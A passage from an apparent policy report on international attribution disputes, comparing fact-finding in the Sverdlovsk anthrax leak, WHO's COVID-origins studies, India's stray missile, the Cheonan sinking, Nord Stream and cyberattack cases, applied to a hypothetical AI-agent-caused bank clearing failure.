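Five men who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to the laboratory, which helped to fix the date. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, for most of the day, and it seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

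*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) also reported that autopsies showed the victims had inhaled the spores, whereas the Soviet doctors had described an intestinal disease. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. The Moscow Times quoted Meselson calling the findings "definitive proof". They are very strong evidence of where and when the spores escaped, but the team could not say what the laboratory had been doing with anthrax or why the spores escaped. The equivalent in the clearing case would be identifying the company's server but not the instruction.

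The political opening in 1992 mainly gave the team permission to walk around and talk to people. A newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and in 1979 the region's Communist Party chief, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. He released no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. According to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*, Russia still treats the cause as an open question. The wind readings came from the city's airport, but the researchers obtained them from an archive in Colorado, where the KGB could not confiscate them.

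### Wuhan: equal numbers, unequal data

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it to identify the "zoonotic source" of the new coronavirus, wording that presupposed the virus came from an animal. WHO (2020) promised in the study's terms of reference not to exclude any hypothesis. The planned studies covered hospital records, stored blood, sewage and the animals sold at Wuhan's markets. They included no laboratory audit, although the Wuhan Institute of Virology had worked on bat coronaviruses for years. China and WHO both had to approve the team's final membership.

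#### What the joint team saw

The joint team that studied the origins of COVID-19 in China had seventeen Chinese members and seventeen from other countries or international organisations (WHO 2021). WHO sent China the names of the ten outside experts in advance, and China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. The team reached all its conclusions jointly and had no neutral majority to settle a disagreement, unlike the Dogger Bank commission of 1905, which could outvote its Russian admiral.

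The joint study lasted 28 days. The foreign members spent the first 14 in quarantine, meeting their Chinese colleagues by video. After that they could visit sites in Wuhan, but only on an agreed schedule. They visited hospitals, markets, disease control centres, an exhibition about the epidemic and, on 3 February, the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

Chinese researchers had already done most of the studies, and the foreign members reviewed the results. In the largest study, 233 health institutions searched 76,253 patient records from October and November 2019 for early cases. They identified 92 possible cases and rejected them all after tests and further review. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, told reporters that the team had asked for the raw data on 174 patients who fell ill that December and received only a summary.

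The team rated four explanations on a five-step scale. WHO's later advisory group reconsidered them in 2025.

| How the virus reached people | Joint team, 2021 | Did the team propose follow-up studies? | Advisory group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one animal species through another | Likely to very likely | Yes | An animal origin is best supported, but nobody has found the source |
| Directly from an animal | Possible to likely | Yes | As above |
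| On frozen food | Possible | Yes | No new evidence for it |
| Through a laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | No | Impossible to rule out or prove without more information |

Any scientist could check some of the arguments against a laboratory accident. For example, the closest known virus was too distant to be the direct ancestor, and related viruses in animals shared features that some people had thought artificial. But other arguments depended on the laboratories' own reports of no suspicious illness among their staff, no antibodies in staff blood and no closely related virus in their collections. Four years later, WHO was still asking for the health records and safety documents that might confirm those reports.

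The joint report's treatment of frozen food makes its rating of the laboratory hypothesis look worse. The report conceded that frozen food contaminated with the virus would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not circulating widely, yet called it possible and recommended more research. This explanation also pointed most directly to other countries. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the foreign half of the team, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention a laboratory accident only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

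On the day the report came out, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said its assessment of the laboratory hypothesis had not been extensive enough and offered to send specialists. In a statement reproduced by WOAH, the world animal health organisation, he said that "all hypotheses remain on the table".

#### China's account

China maintains that it cooperated fully. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) described China's conduct as "open, transparent and cooperative". Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese half of the study team, said both halves worked with the same data in Wuhan and that Chinese law did not allow some of it to leave the country. In July 2021 China rejected a WHO plan for a second phase that included laboratory audits. Its ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, later called the joint study's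 conclusions "quite clear" and said it was time to send teams elsewhere, Hit 96.7 reported.

Part of this defence is fair. China admitted foreign scientists to the institute under suspicion, whereas Meselson's team conducted no interviews inside Compound 19 even after the Soviet Union collapsed. Patient privacy is also a real concern, but it does not explain why WHO could not see the laboratories' safety procedures.

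#### An independent group without access

WHO replaced the joint team with a standing panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. According to Health Policy Watch, WHO wanted the next studies to re-examine the raw data from the earliest cases. The new panel was independent of China, but it had even less access than the joint team.

WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) reports that most published evidence supported an animal origin and that the panel found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation of the virus. The panel could not assess the possibility of a laboratory accident. It had seen no original raw data from any source. China had not supplied everything WHO requested, nor had Germany or the United States. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors, as did a fourth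 member, who resigned.

WHO (2025) listed what China had not shared: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quoted a critic who thought the WHO report "adds almost nothing" to the work of independent researchers. That is fair about the science, but the panel recorded exactly what was missing and refused to rate the hypothesis that depended on the missing information. In a later Nature article, *COVID's origins*, 23 of the panel's 27 original members repeated that most of the evidence favours an animal source.

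Missing data are not proof of a laboratory accident, because a state may also withhold evidence that could help to clear it. In early 2023, Chinese scientists briefly posted genetic sequences from swabs they had taken at the Huanan market three years before. Foreign researchers downloaded them and found traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the Covid-19 virus, in some of the swabs that had tested positive for it. The data China had held back did not show that the animals were infected, but they fit an animal origin better than a laboratory one and might have helped to clear its laboratories.

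### A missile fired by accident

India's accidental missile launch is the closest parallel to State A's claim that nobody ordered the attack. On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival, and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military publicly described the flight the next evening. India did not acknowledge the launch until 11 March, although the two armies have a hotline.

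India's defence ministry called the missile incident "deeply regrettable", blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and ordered an internal inquiry. Pakistan said that was not enough and demanded a joint investigation. Its foreign ministry asked why India had taken so long to speak, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, why missiles were ready to fire during maintenance, and whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling it. Pakistan could reconstruct the flight from the wreckage and a radar track, but only India could answer the questions about the launch.

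India never agreed to a joint investigation. In August 2022 its air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. India did not publish the inquiry's report. Its explanation had changed from equipment failure to human error, and Pakistan could not check either version. Pakistan rejected the findings as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint investigation.

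The United States had said within a week that it saw no sign of anything but an accident. An unarmed missile that hit nothing of military value would also have made little sense as an attack. Pakistan did not retaliate, so the lack of a credible inquiry did little immediate damage. The clearing failure would be harder to leave unresolved, because an attacker might well send a command that stops a country's wages.

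More details emerged because one of the dismissed officers went to court in Delhi, where he argued that his training had covered maintenance, not operations. In reply, the air force disclosed that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged into a junction box, which made the launch possible. Pakistan's diplomats had not obtained even this information. An employee whom the company in State A blamed for the clearing failure might have a similar motive to bring the log into court.

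### When the host's account changes

Early international reports often repeat what the host state says. INSAG-1 did so, and the joint team in Wuhan did so on laboratory safety. The truth has sometimes come out after a government fell, but there are few independent examples. INSAG-7 appeared and Meselson's team entered Sverdlovsk in 1992, and Russia handed over the Flight 007 recorders in 1993. All three followed the opening and collapse of the Soviet Union, so they are closer to one example than three. Syria after Assad is a second example.

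Governments have also changed their story while staying in power. The Soviet Union admitted the control rod flaw in 1987, Iran admitted after three days that it had shot down the Ukrainian airliner, and Putin eventually conceded that Russian missiles had exploded beside the Azerbaijani airliner. In each case outsiders already had evidence that did not fit the official version. This evidence probably mattered as much as any political change, though it did not force the governments to explain everything.

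These examples are also biased toward inaccurate first accounts, because a host that was accurate from the start has nothing to correct and its case attracts few historians. India may well have told the truth about its missile, but it refused to show Pakistan the evidence, so Pakistan would have had difficulty telling a true explanation from a false one.

Investigators of the clearing failure could not wait for State A's government to fall before getting its records. If A gave them only a summary of the company's log, they could still establish which commands reached B's computers and list the records they had requested but not received. The Wuhan team rated the likelihood of a laboratory accident without seeing the relevant records. These investigators should not rate the likelihood that an official was involved until they had seen the records that could show it.

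## Evidence gathered by one side: a warship, pipelines and cyberattacks

If State A shared nothing, State B would have to rely on its own evidence and on help from friendly states. South Korea investigated this way after one of its warships sank in 2010. Germany has done the same since saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, as have most governments that have accused another state of a cyberattack.

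### The *Cheonan*

On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing forty-six sailors. Three weeks later the North's state news service quoted an unnamed military commentator who denied that North Korea was involved, according to Security Council Report's *Naval Incident in the Yellow Sea* (2010).

South Korea set up a Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group, in which North Korea took no part. About fifty South Koreans worked with 24 experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. Canada joined a separate team that assessed the intelligence. Apart from Sweden, the foreign countries involved were the United States and its allies.

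On 20 May the group concluded in *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* that a torpedo made in North Korea had exploded underwater beside the ship. The group's evidence became harder for outsiders to check as the accusation became more specific.

| Claim | Evidence | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| An underwater explosion broke the ship | Hull plates bent upwards, traces of military explosives, a seismic signal | The foreign members examined the wreck, and seismologists had their own recordings |
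| The weapon was a North Korean torpedo | Propellers, a motor and steering gear that a trawler had dredged up five days earlier; a match with drawings of a torpedo North Korea offered for export; a handwritten "No. 1" in Korean | Reporters saw the remains, but South Korea did not say how it got the drawings |
| A North Korean submarine fired it | Allied intelligence that small submarines had left a naval base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it | Almost nothing |

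#### The scientific dispute

At first South Korea released very little. Nautilus Institute's *Politics in Command* criticised the fact that in June the public had only a five-page statement with unverifiable assertions, although there were rumours of a 400-page version. The government published a full report in September, after opinions had hardened. Officials had also made an embarrassing mistake on 20 May by displaying a diagram of the wrong torpedo.

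The best-known critics were Seung-Hun Lee, a physicist at the University of Virginia, and J. J. Suh, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. They focused on a white powder that investigators had found on both the ship and the torpedo remains. The investigators said it was a form of aluminium oxide left by the explosion, and that a small test blast had produced the same substance. Lee and Panseok Yang, a geochemist, replied that the powder contained too much oxygen to be that oxide and looked like a compound that forms without an explosion, for instance when aluminium corrodes. The investigators attributed the extra oxygen to moisture.

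Lee and Suh also asked how the ink of the "No. 1" could have survived a blast that seemed to have burned off the paint around it. Song Tae-ho, a heat-transfer engineer at the South Korean university KAIST, calculated that the marked surface would have warmed by less than a tenth of a degree, which answers their question well. The powder is a real weakness in the report, but the bent hull and the torpedo parts are evidence that does not depend on it.

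Two seismologists, So Gu Kim and Yefim Gitterman, raised a different objection. In 2012 they estimated from the seismic and sound recordings that the charge was equivalent to 136 kilograms of TNT, well below the investigators' figure. They thought it matched mines that South Korea had laid in the area decades earlier and abandoned. Their work supports the finding of an underwater explosion but conflicts with the finding that a torpedo caused it. It does not explain how the remains of a North Korean torpedo came to be at the site.

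The South Korean authorities made the dispute worse by treating criticism as a crime. Prosecutors investigated a respected civic group that had sent its doubts to the UN Security Council, according to a newspaper article reproduced by DOAM (2010). They also charged Shin Sang-cheol, an opposition party's nominee on the investigation team, with defamation for arguing that the ship had run aground and then hit another vessel. He was finally acquitted twelve years later. In a 2010 Seoul National University poll, only about a third of South Koreans said they trusted the official findings.

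#### North Korea's offer and the Security Council

On the day of the announcement, North Korea offered to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence. South Korea refused and told it to use the commission that supervises the Korean armistice. In November North Korea said that the torpedo remains were aluminium, whereas its own torpedoes were made of a steel alloy, and it offered a sample of the alloy. South Korea dismissed the claim. A sample chosen by the suspect would have proved little, but North Korean inspectors could have put such arguments to the investigators in May, before South Korea asked other states to take a side.

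South Korea let in a team of Russian naval experts, who spent about a week there in early June. The South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh reported in July that the experts doubted the torpedo finding and suspected that the ship had touched the bottom and then set off a mine. Neither government released the team's conclusions, so critics could quote the rumour but others had no text to check it against.

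In June, South Korea took the case to the Security Council and attached the investigation's report to its letter. China and Russia would not accept a text that blamed North Korea. The Council's statement of 9 July expressed "deep concern" in view of the investigators' conclusion that North Korea was responsible (UN Security Council, 2010). It also took note of North Korea's denial and condemned "the attack" without saying who had carried it out. North Korea's ambassador called this a great diplomatic victory.

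Two weeks later the United States sent the Council a report of another inquiry, by the American-led UN Command in South Korea (*Letter dated 23 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative*), but the Council did not change its position. South Korea's allies still considered the finding credible and backed the South's trade restrictions on the North. But the finding did not persuade the two permanent Council members whose agreement was needed for a formal accusation, neither of which had anyone on the team.

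### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipes, which Russia had built to carry gas to Germany. The blasts occurred in the Danish and Swedish economic zones. Denmark, Sweden and Germany considered forming a joint team like the one that handled the MH17 criminal case, but the Swedish prosecutor declined because members would have had to share information kept secret for national security. The three states therefore ran separate inquiries and exchanged what they chose to. If even friendly states kept secrets from one another, State A and State B are unlikely to pool everything they know.

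Russia, whose state company Gazprom owned most of the pipelines, asked to take part and got no access. In March 2023 it asked the Security Council to have the Secretary-General set up an independent international commission. Only China and Brazil voted with Russia, and the other twelve members abstained, leaving the proposal six votes short. The United States called it an attempt to discredit ongoing national investigations. Russia did have a motive to discredit them, but its company's property had also been damaged. Sputnik (2026) reported that Russia's spokesman still complains that it repeatedly requested data and never received any.

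Sweden and Denmark closed their inquiries in February 2024 without charging or naming anyone. Sweden said it lacked jurisdiction and gave its material to Germany. Denmark said the explosions were sabotage but that it had insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark.

#### The German case

Germany's investigators have been much more specific. In December 2025 the country's Federal Court of Justice ruled on whether to keep a suspect, the former Ukrainian officer Serhii Kuznietsov, in custody. The ruling, BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025), sets out the evidence.

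- Metal from the explosion sites carried residues of RDX and HMX, explosives with almost exclusively military uses. In January 2023 investigators found the same two explosives below deck on a sailing yacht, the *Andromeda*, which nobody had rented since.
- A middleman had chartered the yacht with forged papers and asked for a boat without the usual position transmitter. The crew kept no logbook, and nobody reclaimed the deposit.
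- Witnesses saw the yacht in the area around the Danish island of Bornholm, near the pipelines, and later saw people unloading diving equipment from it in a German harbour.
- Polish border data showed that a passenger in the minibus that collected the crew had carried a Ukrainian passport in a false name. An expert compared its photograph with Kuznietsov's real passport and was almost certain that they showed the same man.

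The judges thought it highly likely that a foreign state had ordered the attack. They inferred this from the explosives, the professional execution, the false identity documents and the political motive of cutting off Russian gas. They applied the standard of strong suspicion, which is enough to detain a suspect but not to convict one.

Kuznietsov's own lawyers supported this inference. They denied that he was involved, but argued that another state had obviously commissioned the attack so that he could claim the immunity available to agents of a foreign state. The court agreed that a state had commissioned it but refused him immunity, holding that immunity does not cover covert violence that violates another country's sovereignty. His legal interest therefore conflicts with Ukraine's political interest. Lawyers for the company's employee in State A might likewise argue that he was following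 a government order, whatever his government said.

German prosecutors indicted Kuznietsov in the summer of 2026 and went further than the judges by alleging that he had acted on the orders of Ukrainian authorities, as Ford (2026) reported in *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*. They have not said which authorities. A week after the prosecutors' statement, Ukraine's prosecutor general said his own inquiry had so far found no evidence of official involvement and proposed a joint investigation team with Germany, according to Taha (2026) in *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*. North Korea in 2010 and Russia after the Salisbury poisoning also offered joint investigations only after they were accused.

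The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. The defence asked the court to end it, arguing that Kuznietsov was still a serving soldier and that Ukrainian secrecy law prevented him from speaking. The judges refused because a foreign country's conditions of service do not limit a defendant's freedom to testify in Germany, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026). He may still stay silent. The court also refused to let the two pipeline companies join as co-plaintiffs, according to FinanzNachrichten (2026), so Russia's side has no formal role in the courtroom either.

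Boikov and Kostina (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that by early December the judges had held almost a third of the hearings planned through June 2027 and had not set a date for a verdict. Even a conviction might not establish who ordered the bombing. Russia is already demanding to know, according to The National's *Ukrainian ex-officer stands trial in Germany over Nord Stream bombing* (2026), and has long accused the United States of staging the explosions.

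In October 2025, a Polish court refused to hand over a second suspect, a diver, to Germany, reasoning that an attack on an aggressor's pipeline in a just war was not a crime. The disagreement was more about law than about facts. Germany's factual case is more credible because Germany is one of Ukraine's main supporters and had strong political reasons to prefer another culprit, whereas South Korea accused its enemy.

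### How analysts attribute a cyberattack

Investigators of an intrusion usually start with the victim's computers, as B's investigators would, and compare what they find with earlier attacks, but each clue can mislead them.

| Clue | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | The same programmers wrote two pieces of malware | Anyone with a copy of the old malware can reuse parts of it |
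| Servers and web addresses | The same group rented or controlled them | Intruders can hijack another group's servers |
| Working hours and language settings | Where the programmers live | A programmer can change a computer's clock or language |
| Intelligence, such as intercepted messages | The people involved and their orders | Outsiders cannot check it |

The hours when programmers build malware can suggest where they work. In 2014 the security company FireEye studied malware from a group it called APT28 and found that the group's programmers had built 96 per cent of the samples between Monday and Friday, and 89 per cent between eight in the morning and six in the evening in the time zone of Moscow and St Petersburg. An AI agent would leave no such pattern, because it can work at any hour.

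Several clues are harder to fake than one because a forger has to get them all right, but their agreement is weaker evidence if the same forger planted them. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that a Russian group, Turla, had taken over Iranian hackers' servers and tools and used them against its own targets. Some of the victims could have correctly traced the attack to an Iranian server and still blamed the wrong country. Investigators in the clearing case could make the same mistake if a third state had stolen the agent's credentials.

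#### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware knocked out the organisers' wireless network, website and ticketing. Technicians worked through the night to restore them. Analysts named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found similarities to tools linked to North Korea, China and Russia.

The most persuasive clue pointed to North Korea, but it was forged. Microsoft's programming software adds a hidden header recording which tools built a program. The header in the attackers' program exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program and found that the programmers had used newer tools than the header listed. Someone had copied it from the Lazarus malware, presumably expecting analysts to find it.

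Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, investigated the attackers' servers and followed a trail of booby-trapped documents to a web address that Russian hackers had used against American election systems in 2016. In October 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with both the Olympic attack and NotPetya in a single indictment. Russia denied the accusations.

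Kaspersky's role deserves weight because the company is based in Moscow. It discredited the evidence against the most convenient alternative suspect, although it did not name Russia.

#### Why governments keep their best evidence

Technical clues often identify a group of hackers but not who directed them. Evidence of that tends to come from spying, and publishing it can end the spying. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, it released so little evidence that many security experts doubted the claim. The New York Times reported a month later that the United States had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Dutch intelligence reportedly watched a Russian hacking group through a security camera in the group's building. Publishing the pictures would have made the camera useless as a source.

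Secrecy can also hide a weak case, and outsiders cannot tell when it does. Companies, too, withhold details to protect customers or their detection methods. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused its AI model Claude, the withheld details limited what outsiders could test.

### Proposals for a neutral attribution body

Several groups have suggested that someone other than the victim should gather the evidence. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an international organisation in which experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine major cyberattacks and publish the evidence against the state responsible. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but unlike that agency, it would have had no inspectors whom states had agreed by treaty to admit.

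Later that year John Davis and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Stateless Attribution*, a study sponsored by Microsoft. *Stateless Attribution* proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments and consist of technical, legal and policy experts from companies and universities in many countries. The consortium would investigate a major attack if the victim asked and cooperated, and would publish its methods and findings so that others could criticise them. The banks in the clearing case could call it in even if State B's government preferred its own inquiry. But it would have no right to see the log in State A, and it would receive intelligence only if a government chose to share it.

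In 2018 ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, made a more modest suggestion that a network of independent organisations review one another's attributions. These reviews would catch careless work, and they would also catch copied headers if the reviewers received the malware itself.

The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that having many competing attributions was better than relying on a single central body, at least for now. She wanted accusing states to publish enough detail for others to cross-check. Governments have objected to a central body for different reasons. Since 2017, the European Union has held that attribution is a sovereign political decision, which each state makes using all the intelligence it has. An outside body could contradict a government, clear a suspect because it had not seen the secret evidence, or press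 a government to accuse a trading partner at a bad moment.

States often accused have called for more proof, but a body able to provide it would threaten them most. No government has adopted either plan. Microsoft instead helped found the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva in 2019, which assists victims and documents attacks but has no official authority to judge them.

### What states have agreed instead

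In 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should consider all the relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution. Under another, they should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack from their territory hits another country's critical infrastructure. The group also wrote in its report that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", but it did not specify to whom or with how much evidence, so an accuser can claim to have complied after briefing a few allies in private.

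States also have a directory of contact points, which the UN opened in May 2024. Each participating government can list a diplomat and a technical official for others to reach in an emergency. In the clearing failure, the directory would help B find the right person in A within minutes, but that person would have no duty to hand over a log or even confirm that one exists.

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that the United States and China would respond promptly to each other's requests for information and assistance about malicious cyber activity. Each government would help the other investigate cybercrime and collect electronic evidence, as far as its own laws allowed, and report back on the results. Ministers would review the responses twice a year, and officials would use a hotline for urgent problems.

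In one early case, hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and American officials suspected Chinese intelligence. China arrested several people shortly before Xi's visit, and that December its state news agency said the theft was an ordinary crime, not the work of the state. The United States, as the requesting side, had no independent way to tell whether China had arrested the right people. The ministerial meetings lapsed after 2017, and in 2018 the United States accused China of breaking a separate promise, made at the same summit, not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

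UN negotiations have moved from a series of temporary groups to a permanent forum, which states agreed in July 2025 to call the Global Mechanism. Members can use it to discuss the norms and improve the directory, but it decides by consensus, so any state that expects to be accused can block a proposal for investigators.

### What outside experts add when the accused is absent

Foreign experts can limit their endorsement to what they have examined themselves. In the final report of the *Cheonan* inquiry, the Swedish team endorsed only the findings relevant to its own participation, while the American, British and Australian teams endorsed the conclusions as a whole. A sceptic would probably find Sweden's narrower endorsement more useful. In the clearing case, experts could similarly confirm the sequence of commands that reached B's computers without vouching for B's spies.

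Experts chosen by the accuser also bring loyalties to their own governments. More allies on the *Cheonan* team would have done little to persuade China, but one Chinese engineer who accepted the torpedo remains as evidence might have changed the argument in the Security Council. B should look for experts in countries friendly to A and invite them before it names a culprit. South Korea invited the Russians after announcing its conclusion, when agreeing with it would have been a diplomatic concession. It also seems to have had no agreement requiring them to publish their findings, so B should secure one before the experts see any evidence.

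## Theory and survey experiments on who believes a finding

An engineer from a country friendly to State A would be valuable on State B's team because B could not count on the engineer's agreement. Political scientists have used similar reasoning to explain why powerful states work through international organisations. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that a state planning to coerce another gains from going through a neutral institution such as the UN Security Council, whose members have varied and representative interests. Foreign leaders and their publics learn from its involvement about the state's intentions and the consequences of its policy. They would learn very little from the approval of the state's own allies, who would probably have approved anyway.

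### How much a finding tells an outsider

An investigator's finding is likewise informative because it could have gone the other way. Suppose a third state, C, thinks there is a 50% chance that A ordered the attack on B's banks. The table compares three possible investigators. Their chances of clearing A are invented, and C's resulting beliefs are calculated from them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

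| Investigator | Chance of clearing an innocent A | Chance of clearing a guilty A | C's belief in A's innocence if the investigator clears A | C's belief in A's innocence if the investigator blames A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own ministry | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |
| Independent panel | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Panel of B's allies | 50% | 2% | 96% | 34% |

The ministry's report does not change C's view. B's allies would persuade C even more than the independent panel would if they cleared A, but much less if they blamed A. Admiral Dubasov's concession in 1905 was likewise more persuasive than his dissent, because it went against his own side's interest.

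C can make this calculation only if it knows roughly how biased each investigator is. An accused state will try to make every investigator look as biased as a panel of B's allies. *Cyber Attrition* reports that when the United States blamed China for the 2015 theft of its personnel records, China called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific". The paper then raises the question of what a responsible and scientific attribution would look like. Unless governments agree on an answer before an incident, the accused state can reject any method the investigators use.

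### When an innocent state would open its records

Suppose the independent panel asks A for the company's log, and A knows whether it ordered the attack. A loses 10 points if the panel blames it, because courts and other governments can act on the finding, and nothing if the panel clears it. The panel is wrong one time in ten, so by handing over the log, A loses 1 point on average if it is innocent and 9 if it is guilty.

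A can also refuse. Other states then punish it on suspicion, by 4 points if they still think guilt and innocence equally likely and by 8 if they are sure it is guilty. This punishment is lighter than the one after a finding of guilt because some governments will not impose sanctions without proof.

| State A | Average loss if it opens the log | Loss if it refuses and others remain undecided | Loss if it refuses and others assume guilt |
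|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, no secrets in the log | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Guilty, no secrets in the log | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Innocent, secrets worth 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Innocent, secrets worth 8 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

If the log contains no secrets, an innocent A opens it however others would interpret a refusal, and a guilty A refuses. Other governments can work this out, so they treat refusal as a sign of guilt and raise the penalty for it from 4 points to 8. A guilty A still refuses, because it would lose 9 points by opening the log, but other governments can infer from the refusal what the log would probably have shown.

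But the log may well contain secrets. It could show rivals how the company builds its agent, or reveal that A's intelligence service used the same servers for something unrelated. If exposure would lose A 5 points, an innocent A loses 6 in total by opening the log. If others would remain undecided after a refusal, an innocent A refuses. A guilty A refuses too, so others are right to remain undecided. If others would assume guilt, an innocent A opens the log to avoid losing 8. Only a guilty A then refuses, so others are right to assume guilt. Either interpretation of a refusal proves correct if A expects others to adopt it, so it would help if governments agreed beforehand which one they would use.

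Once the secrets are worth more than 7 points, an innocent A refuses a joint inquiry even if everyone will think it guilty. India's refusal to let Pakistan investigate the stray missile would fit this case, since a joint inquiry might have taught Pakistan how the missile worked, but it would also fit a government with something to hide.

The argument also fails when a state is sure the investigators will blame it. In this example, an innocent A that sees more than an 80% chance of being blamed will refuse, even if the log contains no secrets and others assume it is guilty. The mandate of the UN Human Rights Council's flotilla mission presupposed violations, so Israel's refusal to cooperate was weak evidence of what its soldiers had done.

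Real governments may not know whether they are innocent. If A's leaders are only 70 per cent sure that none of their services was involved, they can expect to lose 3.4 points by opening the log, or 8.4 points if doing so also reveals secrets worth 5. They would then refuse to open it, although they are probably innocent.

Opening the log is less risky for a state if the investigator can keep secrets, and technical safeguards could also reduce the risk. Research on international organisations, in areas from nuclear proliferation to foreign investment, has found that states disclose more to bodies equipped to protect sensitive information. But everyone else then has to trust the investigator's account of what it saw.

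### Does legal language make a report less convincing?

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing forty-two people. The US military, NATO, the UN mission in Afghanistan and the charity all investigated. Seven months later they still disagreed about basic facts such as the timing of the attack.

The legal scholar Shiri Krebs (2020) argues that legal language makes such disputes worse, and that in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict it provokes backlash, anger and denial. She tested this in a 2017 survey experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 people in Israel. She had already counted 66 UN fact-finding missions between 1945 and 2015. The UN had told 95 per cent of them to investigate alleged violations of international law, but only seventeen mandates mentioned fact-finding.

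Krebs had also run two experiments on representative samples of Americans. In April 2014, she had 2,000 people read an invented report about US Marines in Afghanistan who chased an attacker into a market and killed him along with four unarmed bystanders. The facts were the same in every version, but she randomly varied the conclusion (the Marines had violated international law, committed war crimes, or done neither) and the institution that issued the report (the UN, a US military court or a US federal court).

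Readers judged the report by whether they liked its conclusion. Liberals thought it was fairer when it blamed the Marines, while conservatives thought it was fairer when it cleared them. Moderates rated both versions about equally. Using the words "war crimes" instead of "violating international law" lowered the fairness rating slightly, by about 5 per cent.

The name of the institution did not significantly help people accept an unwelcome conclusion, but it did affect the gap between liberals and conservatives. When the report blamed the Marines, the two groups differed by 26 points out of 100 if it came from the UN and by 18 if it came from the military court.

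The other experiment, in December 2013, divided 1,000 people into five groups. One group read only the facts. Each of the others also read that the Marines had acted legally, illegally, morally or immorally. People who read that the Marines had broken the law were no more willing to condemn or prosecute them than people who read that the Marines had obeyed it. People who read that the Marines had violated "universal moral standards" were about nine points more willing to prosecute than people who read that they had violated international law. Krebs concludes that legal fact-finding is a poor way to settle what happened or to win support for punishment.

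Her evidence is better on punishment than on facts. Every version of the 2014 experiment included a legal judgment, so it cannot show that liberals and conservatives would have agreed about a report that left the law out. Moral language might also be a bad choice between rival states, because it seems to make people more eager to punish. The "war crimes" result still gives the investigators in the clearing case some reason to write "commands" instead of "attack" if they can show that the company's agent sent the commands but not why.

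### Denials, and who makes the accusation

A guilty state can also deny everything, and this seems to work surprisingly well. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) told Americans about a fictional attack that sank two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. All participants read evidence of which country was responsible. Half then read that the country had claimed responsibility, and the other half that it had denied any involvement. The researchers measured support for four responses, from public condemnation to war, and combined the answers into a single score from 0 to 100.

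| Accused country | Respondents | Evidence | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 954 | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | Down by nearly 14 points |
| Qatar | 477 | The same, for Qatar | About half as large again |
| Iran | 492 | Sailors' accounts, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | Less than a quarter of the first effect, and not statistically significant by the planned test |

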